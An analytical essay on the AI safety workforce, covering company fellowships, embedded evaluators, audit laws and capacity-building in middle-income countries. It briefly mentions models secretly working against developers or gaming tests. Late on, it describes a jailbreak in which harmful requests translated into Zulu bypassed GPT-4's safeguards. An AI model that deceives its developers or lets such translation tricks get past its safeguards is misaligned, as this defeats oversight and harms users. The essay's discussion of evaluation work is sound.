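Other companies have reorganized too. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Google DeepMind, by contrast, created a new organization for AI safety and alignment in February 2024.

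### Company fellowships

Anthropic's fellowship is the better documented of the two main company programmes. For its 2026 cohorts, it offered four months of full-time research at $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. The weekly pay comes to roughly $16,700 a month, over three times MATS's stipend. Anthropic reports that more than 40 percent of the first cohort later joined the company full time.

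Anthropic hired more than 40 percent of the programme's fellows, which is a high rate, and gave them the long supervised jobs that most beginners lack. But the rate doesn't measure how many researchers the programme added to the field, since Anthropic would presumably have filled many of those jobs anyway. The fellows it didn't hire matter more for the supply of people outside the company.

The first OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, so nobody knows yet how many fellows OpenAI will hire. If nearly all the best fellows join OpenAI, the fellowship is mainly a recruitment scheme, though still a useful one.

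### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, AI companies began to create a different kind of demand, for outsiders who work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to use independent evaluators or auditors.

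Six METR employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto their reports.

OpenAI followed in November with four organizations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

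Transluce's terms are the most detailed. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of past tests. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full findings (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

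Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complains that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and it expects to deepen the arrangements.

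These programmes use up scarce people quickly. The six evaluators at Anthropic equal about a sixth of METR's staff in August. If five companies each wanted a team that size, they would need 30 people, almost all of METR's staff. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks.

The companies don't pay for most of this work. METR took no money from Anthropic for that assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though both companies provide computing resources. Refusing payment protects the evaluators' independence, but it means donors must fund work that companies have promised will happen. If donations fall, evaluators could lose their jobs despite those promises.

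AI companies can also hire evaluators or buy their organizations. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include waiting periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These rules should help with individuals but wouldn't necessarily stop a company from buying an entire organization.

Trust is also an issue, because some evaluators have faced attacks over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Recruiting from consulting, computer security and accounting would add people and make that criticism harder to sustain.

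### What a company could promise

A company could commit to a minimum share of safety staff. If the four companies on Olson's list raised that share from 3.4 to 5 percent of their 11,000 employees, they would need about 177 more people. Hiring them all in one year would probably empty several nonprofits of staff, so a gradual increase would be better. The commitment would also need a fixed definition of safety work, because otherwise a company could meet almost any target by relabelling other jobs.

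Paid mentoring would do more for the supply of researchers. Suppose a third of the 373 people are senior enough to supervise, and each spends four hours a week mentoring people outside their company. That is about 500 hours a week, enough to give 100 beginners five hours each. A company could start within weeks, but it would have to count mentoring as part of the job, or people would drop it whenever a model was close to release.

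Secondments, in which a company lends staff to another employer and keeps paying them, could get around government pay limits. Anthropic has a somewhat similar scheme. TNW reports that the company has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, or $150,000 each, though not specifically for safety research. A government institute that borrows company researchers should keep them away from any assessment of their employer.

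A company could support outside evaluators by paying into a fund several years in advance and letting an independent board choose who gets the money. At $500,000 a year per person, including overheads, a team of six would cost $3 million a year, which is very little for a company able to consider a $5 billion acquisition.

All of these promises are weakest in a slump, when the field would need them most, except where the money is already in an independent fund. A company that is cutting jobs can abandon a staffing target as easily as OpenAI closed its teams.

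### Demand created by law

If the law requires a task, a company has to pay for it even in bad years. Legal deadlines also give people notice of future jobs, which students in a cobweb cycle normally lack. Someone who reads in late 2026 that a state will require audits from 2028 has more than a year to prepare.

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the main state rules for companies building the most advanced models. The last column is an inference from the tasks.

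| Law | Main tasks | Who would probably do them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Company risk, legal and security staff |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | The same staff, with people on call |
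| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | Outside evaluators, consultants and accounting firms |
| EU AI Act, with powers to fine since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; the European Commission can test models itself | Company evaluators, outside testers and EU staff |

Most of these tasks involve documenting and managing risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California and EU rules. It sets out how the company handles risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. A company that already does the underlying tests may need only a few extra people to write such a document.

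Only Illinois clearly requires a new group of outside auditors. If ten developers each needed an audit as large as Apollo's OpenAI project, which took six people four months, the work would amount to 20 full-time jobs. If each audit kept six people busy all year, it would amount to 60. Those jobs would provide a valuable core of steady work for a technical field of about 600 people, but they would employ very few of the 2,000 or more fellows who train in a year.

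The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. But it excuses a company that searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. So a shortage of evaluators can reduce the legal demand that would otherwise encourage more people to train as evaluators.

Laws can change as well. In July 2026 the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems, some until August 2028, so anyone who had trained for the work those rules would create has to wait for it.

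### The example of financial auditing

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It required companies listed on US stock exchanges to assess their financial controls every year and, in most cases, to have an outside auditor check the assessment. Accounting firms needed many more staff, and the number of accounting graduates rose substantially over the next decade. Companies still had to buy audits during the 2008 financial crisis.

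The demand could still fall. After companies complained about the cost, regulators replaced the rules for auditing financial controls with looser ones in 2007, and Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from these audits in 2010. From the late 2010s the number of accounting graduates fell even though the law still required audits, so steady demand doesn't guarantee that young people will want the jobs.

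The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on auditor independence would transfer well to AI. The Act bars accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it makes senior members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client. It also created a regulator for auditors, funded by a compulsory fee on listed companies in proportion to their size. A similar fee on AI developers could pay evaluators without letting any company choose its own evaluator.

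The comparison is weaker when it comes to the work itself. In 2002, auditors already had detailed accounting standards, professional exams and tens of thousands of trained colleagues. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a model may score well on a company's tests only because it learned to pass them.

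### Would compliance take people away from research?

If Cotra is right, a law that requires audits too early could do harm, because companies would want the people best able to invent better tests to conduct the required audits. A METR researcher says a staff shortage already limits how many questions the organization can study, especially about how models reason internally. Assigning staff to annual audits would leave fewer people to work on those questions.

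The conflict is less severe when the audit is also research. METR could not have estimated the speed of Anthropic's progress without internal data. But because of Anthropic's redactions, other researchers can learn only part of what METR found.

Compliance work would also attract people who would never have become safety researchers. Lawyers can check whether a company followed its own framework, and security engineers can test whether someone could steal a model. Chris Painter, METR's president, thinks clear rules would persuade more company employees to join evaluators and that the field could then grow very fast. He may be right about people who want their findings to have consequences, but METR would benefit from such rules, and company shares would still give employees a reason to stay.

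Routine testing could also provide some of the supervised first jobs that beginners lack. A junior auditor who repeats a company's safety tests learns how those tests fail, and could move into research after two or three years. But these jobs may not last long if AI systems take over the testing.

An audit law that locks in today's benchmarks would create steady jobs, but the people in them might spend years measuring the wrong things. Regulators can reduce this risk by letting auditors change their methods each year and requiring them to publish what they tried. Regulators could also set aside part of any fee on developers for research into better tests.

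## Can middle-income countries build capacity that stays?

Most of the companies, donors and laws that create AI safety jobs are in the United States, Britain and the European Union. A researcher in Nairobi or Buenos Aires usually needs a foreign employer or donor to get one of these jobs, and often has to emigrate.

Middle-income countries are those in the middle two of the World Bank's four groups, which are based on average income. India and Kenya are lower-middle-income. China, Brazil, Argentina, Mexico, Colombia and South Africa are upper-middle-income, according to *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a list from ACPE, an American pharmacy accreditor. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) reports that the Philippines moved into the upper-middle-income group in July.

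Boom and bust work differently in middle-income countries. Demand can vanish because a foreign government changes its visa rules, even if local employers still want as many people. The best-trained people can leave during a boom, and the field then loses its future teachers. Public research money is also often less steady. In Argentina, for example, public science spending fell by roughly 30 percent after inflation in 2024.

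### Filipino nurses and American visas

A small chance of a job abroad can be enough to fill a degree program at home. Nurses in the United States earn about 13 times as much as college-educated workers in the Philippines. Suppose a Filipino graduate in another subject earns 1 unit, a nurse who stays earns 0.6, and a nurse in the US earns 13. With a 5 percent chance of emigrating, a nursing student can expect to earn 0.05 × 13 + 0.95 × 0.6, or 1.22, compared with 1 in the other subject. If the US stops issuing visas, the nursing student's expected earnings fall to 0.6.

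In 2000 the US made many more visas available to foreign nurses, but by February 2007 they had run out. *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2021) compares Philippine provinces that had sent many nurses abroad with provinces that had sent few. Nursing enrollment rose faster in the first group after 2000, then lost the whole gain after 2007. Few explanations other than the visa changes would fit both the rise and the fall.

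National nursing enrollment rose from 90,000 in 2000 to over 400,000 in 2006. The number of new graduates peaked at about 113,000 in 2009, two years after the visas ran out. Even in 2006, only about 7,300 nurses left for the US.

Emigration did not leave the Philippines short of nurses. For each additional nurse who went to the US, about nine more people got a Philippine nursing license. But the additional graduates, or their courses, were weaker on average. About 38 percent of the additional examinees passed the licensing exam, compared with 58 percent of examinees before the boom.

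Private colleges made the rapid growth possible. They ran 85 percent of nursing programmes and expanded mostly by adding nursing to existing colleges rather than opening new ones. In provinces where fewer private colleges had room to add nursing, enrollment barely rose. The estimate for new programmes is less certain than the one for enrollment, because it loses statistical significance in several of the economists' checks.

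Most graduates who didn't get a US nursing visa stayed in the Philippines. Abarcar and Theoharides estimate that nursing employment there rose 83 percent, but some of the jobs were poor. A government scheme hired 20,000 nurses for two six-month placements, and other nurses paid hospitals to let them work as "volunteers". Some graduates went to call centers, which paid better than nursing. No data cover all the graduates who never worked as nurses, so nobody knows how many would have been better off studying something else.

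Evidence from Chile is another reason to worry about degrees that colleges add in a hurry. The economists Hastings, Neilson and Zimmerman applied the Norwegian study's method to hundreds of university admission cutoffs, using tax records up to 2011, when Chile was still a middle-income country. Admission raised earnings only for the more selective degrees. The gains were large in health, law and social science, and in selective technology and business courses, but small or negative in arts, humanities and education. A less selective college could therefore fill a new AI degree without raising its graduates' pay.

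### Indian programmers and American visas

India fared better. *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (Khanna and Morales, 2024) studies the H-1B, a temporary US visa for skilled workers. Congress sharply raised the cap on the number of these visas around 1999 and let it fall again in 2004.

These changes should matter most to students on courses with many alumni in the US, who can help them find an employer there. Khanna and Morales used LinkedIn profiles to measure those alumni networks and Indian exam records from 437 colleges to count students. With a 10 percent rise in the cap, a course whose network was one standard deviation stronger than average gained about 1.2 to 1.7 percent more students than an average one. The number who passed their exams rose by about as much.

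Khanna and Morales also found that when the number of migrants to the US from one Indian region and occupation rose by 1 percent, employment in that occupation back home rose by 0.56 percent. Around 2000, there was one Indian-born IT worker in the US for every two in India, so each additional migrant would be associated with about 1.1 additional workers at home. This estimate is rough because the 0.56 percent is an average across occupations, but it suggests a much smaller gain than for nurses.

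The economists then simulated what would have happened if only half as many Indians had gone to the US on H-1B visas between 1995 and 2010. They concluded that the actual level of migration made India's IT output 25 percent higher in 2010. When they assumed that people could not change occupation in response to migration, the model predicted that India would lose from it. The gain therefore depends on many more people learning to program than leave.

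After the US cut its visa cap, engineering enrollment in the most exposed Indian states fell behind for a while but did not collapse. By then Indian companies were hiring. Software had grown from 2 percent of India's exports in 1995 to 26 percent by about 2000, and some migrants came home with useful experience when their visas expired. Philippine hospitals had not expanded in the same way, so nurses who stayed had far fewer good options.

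### Would emigration help AI safety at home?

Emigration raises the number of skilled people at home only if the prospect of leaving leads more people to qualify than actually leave. That requires a training system that can grow, and AI safety fellowships mostly can't grow quickly. A fellowship in Cape Town received more than 1,000 applications in 2025 and took 10 people, so more applicants would not have meant more fellows. AI safety looks more like the Philippine provinces where colleges had little room to add nursing.

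Suppose a city trains five people a year who go into safety work. Half of them emigrate, and a tenth of those who stay leave the field each year. The local workforce levels off at 25, when 2.5 people join and 2.5 leave each year. If nobody emigrated, it would level off at 50. But if half of the five had entered the field only because they hoped to go abroad, stopping emigration would also halve the number of entrants, and the workforce would still level off at 25.

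When a small, selective fellowship has a fixed number of places and plenty of good applicants, the city could probably fill those places without the people who only wanted to leave. So the brain-drain objection is stronger for such a fellowship than it was for nursing. It is weaker for online courses and university machine-learning classes, which can admit many more people and teach skills that are also useful in other jobs.

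The number of emigrants who return also matters. If half of those in the example came back after several years, the local workforce would grow to about 37, and the returnees could supervise others.

### What exists in 2025 and 2026

Local AI safety groups in these countries are new and small. The table covers three of the best documented.

| Place | Programme | Participants | Cost | Main funders |
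| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buenos Aires | AISAR, an in-person research fellowship | 6 in 2025, then 15 | Not published | Coefficient Giving |
| Cape Town | Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, three months | 10 in 2026 | About $20,500 each | Cooperative AI Foundation, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Bogotá | Weekend research competition | 33 in 2026 | About $104 each | Apart Research, a safety research nonprofit |

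The Argentine figures come from *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, a fundraising appeal on Manifund. The Cape Town cost comes from Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, and the cohort size from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The Colombian organizer published a full budget in *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*.

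AISAR grew out of the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which has more than 250 people in its WhatsApp group. BAISH says it helped at least five members, including its own directors, into full-time safety jobs at organizations such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours. It also helped 20 get into outside fellowships and courses, including four in SPAR and eight in the short ML4Good training course. BAISH doesn't report how many of these people still live in Argentina, the figure that matters most for local capacity.

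AI Safety South Africa ran a fellowship in Cape Town with fellows from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, India, Brazil and the United States. The organizers wanted to recruit Africans as well as foreigners who have trouble getting American or British visas. So a middle-income country can attract researchers as well as produce them. The organization had earlier helped at least ten people make major career moves toward AI safety. One became a software engineer at BlueDot Impact and another a MATS fellow.

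The Cape Town budget set aside only 2 percent for computing, or about $410 per fellow for the whole programme, while MATS offers $8,000 a month. The cloud company Lambda donated some computing, but on a budget like this most fellows have to choose theory, small experiments or cheap tests of existing models.

The Bogotá event was one of 17 local hubs for an Apart competition. Project counts give a rough idea of where people are interested: 35 projects came from two Indian cities, 23 from two South African cities, 14 from two Mexican cities, 11 from Bogotá, 8 from two Brazilian cities and 7 from Buenos Aires. Bogotá's teams won 4 of the 13 awards, although most participants had never done AI safety research. A weekend event is a cheap way to find people worth training further, though it can't show who would become a good researcher.

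Kenya and the Philippines had no hub in the competition. The ILINA Program in Nairobi offers early-career researchers a governance or technical track (*Junior Research Fellowship*), and WhiteBox Research began an interpretability fellowship in Manila in 2024. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, founded in 2025, lists at least six university groups. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Nepal*, a group in Nepal budgeted $5,527 for a five-week fellowship and $5,500 for three months of mentoring afterward.

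The organizers in Bogotá and Buenos Aires both describe a shortage of paid staff. In Bogotá, 179 people applied, but one person did most of the work, unpaid, around a full-time job. BAISH, in Buenos Aires, relies on 16 volunteers, and its directors have been paying a part-time operations lead out of their own donations because the grants that cover its running costs can't pay salaries. Its appeal lists a senior full-time role at $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year, which is less than the cost of two places on the Cape Town fellowship. Funding a full-time organizer looks like a better first use of a donor's money than funding more events.

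### China is a different case

China is also an upper-middle-income country, but it has large AI companies, well-funded universities and a government that pays for research, so its AI workforce doesn't depend on foreign donors. MacroPolo, an American think tank, looked at where the researchers behind the best papers at a leading machine-learning conference had studied and worked. Between 2019 and 2022, the share with a first degree from China rose from 29 to 47 percent, and the share working there rose from 11 to 28 percent. Researchers were still leaving in greater numbers than the size of China's industry would suggest, but far more of them had a reason to stay than before.

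These figures are four years old and cover AI research in general. Nobody has published a good count of Chinese safety researchers. Chinese organizations working on safety include Beijing-based Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

As in India, local employers in China gave skilled people a reason to stay. Few other middle-income countries could offer jobs on the same scale. Chinese safety researchers also face a different danger, because a change in government priorities could affect most of their employers at once.

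### Six ways to keep people or bring them back

The strategies differ in what they leave behind when foreign money stops.

| Strategy | What it adds locally | If the foreign funder or employer leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote work for foreign employers | Experience and good pay without emigration | The jobs end quickly, though people with software skills can find other work |
| A local institute | Jobs and supervisors in one place | It closes when its reserves run out, unless it has local income |
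| A university post with foreign funding | Courses and supervision for students | The post survives if the university has agreed to take over the salary |
| Fellowships that help people return | Experienced supervisors | No new people come back, but those with permanent local jobs can stay |
| A regional network | Contacts and mentors across borders | Volunteers can maintain a directory, but travel and events stop |
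| Safety work that local clients need | Local demand | Existing clients can keep paying |

Remote work is the quickest option to arrange, but it can still take people away from the local field, because an employee who spends every hour on a foreign employer's projects trains nobody nearby. Local groups also can't match foreign pay. Anthropic's fellowship pays about $16,700 a month, over five times what BAISH budgets for a senior role. A foreign employer could offset some of the loss to the local field by giving remote staff a few paid hours a week to mentor people in their own city.

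People who have emigrated can do the same. A Colombian alignment engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk in Bogotá by video, and other mentors joined from Europe. The BAISH website lists the Latin American Network for AI Safety, which keeps a directory of experts and works in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A directory costs little and could help a student in a city without a safety researcher find a supervisor elsewhere in the region, provided the supervisor has time.

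Foreign programmes can also bring researchers to a middle-income country. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* advertises about three months of funded research in Cape Town from November 2026. This gives local researchers a chance to meet visiting ones and local organizers some work. But a visiting programme can move to another city the following year, so Cape Town will keep more of the benefit if some visitors continue supervising local students after they leave.

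A university post is a better foundation because it comes with students. The University of Buenos Aires already has a safety research group, and the University of Cape Town hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The British and Canadian governments fund the hub, according to the University of Cape Town's *Join us for the launch of the African Hub on AI Safety*. If that funding ended, professors with permanent posts could continue, while researchers on project money would need other grants.

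Paying a new professor until an older one retires would cost a donor much less here than in a rich country. At $36,000 a year, five years would come to $180,000. But whether the university keeps its promise to take over the salary depends on its budget. A public university whose budget has just fallen by a third may leave the older professor's post empty instead. Several posts at different universities, some of them private, would be safer than one large center.

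India's government has started to create its own demand for AI safety researchers. In January 2025 it announced an AI Safety Institute that would work through universities and other partners. A public institute doesn't need a foreign donor, but its priorities can change when the government's do.

### Paying people to return, or making them

The best-known model for a return fellowship comes from biomedicine. For 35 years the Pew Charitable Trusts have sent young Latin American scientists to American laboratories. *Pew Supports 10 Leading Latin American Scientists* (2026) announces two years of funding for each of its ten fellows. Pew also gives extra money to fellows who go home to start a laboratory, and by its own count about 70 percent have done so. Some would have returned anyway, and Pew hasn't compared its fellows with similar scientists who got no help. Still, the design suits AI safety,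 since the fellow learns from experienced researchers abroad and comes back with the means to supervise others.

Governments sometimes try to force people to return. Visitors on US exchange visas whose skills appear on a list for their home country have to spend two years there before they can get certain work visas or permanent residence. The economist Clemens estimated that this rule applied to between 35,000 and 44,000 highly skilled visitors a year and fell more heavily on relatively advanced economies than on the poorest countries. In December 2024 the US took China, India and many other countries off the list.

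Requiring researchers to return does little good if there is no safety job at home. They may spend two years in unrelated work and then leave again, with less current skills. The requirement could also discourage people from training. In the earlier example, the city gains nothing from stopping emigration if that halves the number of people who enter the field. A donor with $100,000 would do more by paying for someone's first two or three years back home than by supporting rules that keep people there.

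### Whose priorities?

Critics also worry that foreign donors will train people to work on problems that matter mainly to people in San Francisco or London. The Cape Town fellowship is open to some of this criticism, because its topics follow the Cooperative AI Foundation's research goals and none of the eight mentors the foundation names works at an African institution. Fellows could work on something else only if a donor agreed to support it.

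Other programmes start from a local agenda. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a three-month governance fellowship for four researchers from universities in Southern Africa, who help develop the institute's framework for studying AI and justice. The African Hub also aims to make African priorities central to global debates on AI safety, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). Its money comes from Britain and Canada, so foreign funding can support a local agenda, though funders tolerate local priorities more easily while those priorities match their own.

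The objection is weakest when the danger is global. If an advanced AI system escaped human control, people in Kenya would suffer as well as people in California, so Kenyans have as much reason to work on preventing it. Researchers in middle-income countries may also notice dangers that those elsewhere miss. The organizer in Bogotá, for example, added a track on lethal autonomous weapons to Apart's competition and invited a former UN arms-embargo investigator to speak. Colombia has lived with armed conflict for decades, so this was already a local concern.

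Tests in local languages can serve both purposes. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and got GPT-4 to comply 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but developers still can't be sure a safeguard works in a language they haven't tested. A South African researcher who speaks Zulu is well placed to check, and the result is useful to both South African hospitals and the company that built the model.

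Local clients might eventually pay for such work. A bank that uses a chatbot in Spanish needs to know whether the chatbot treats customers fairly, and two speakers in Bogotá presented SESGO, which tests language models for bias in Spanish. Local clients are the most likely source of the kind of domestic demand that protected Indian programmers when the US cut its visas. However, clients will mostly pay to find everyday failures. They have little reason to fund research on models that deceive their developers, so donors will still need to fund it.

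A foreign donor should therefore assume it will leave one day and prepare for that from the first grant. It can put a year of salaries in the local group's bank account and promise a year's notice before it stops funding. For a group with three full-time staff at BAISH's rates, that reserve would cost $108,000. The group would then have a year to find local clients, university posts or another donor, so its organizers would not have to leave for the first job they could find abroad.
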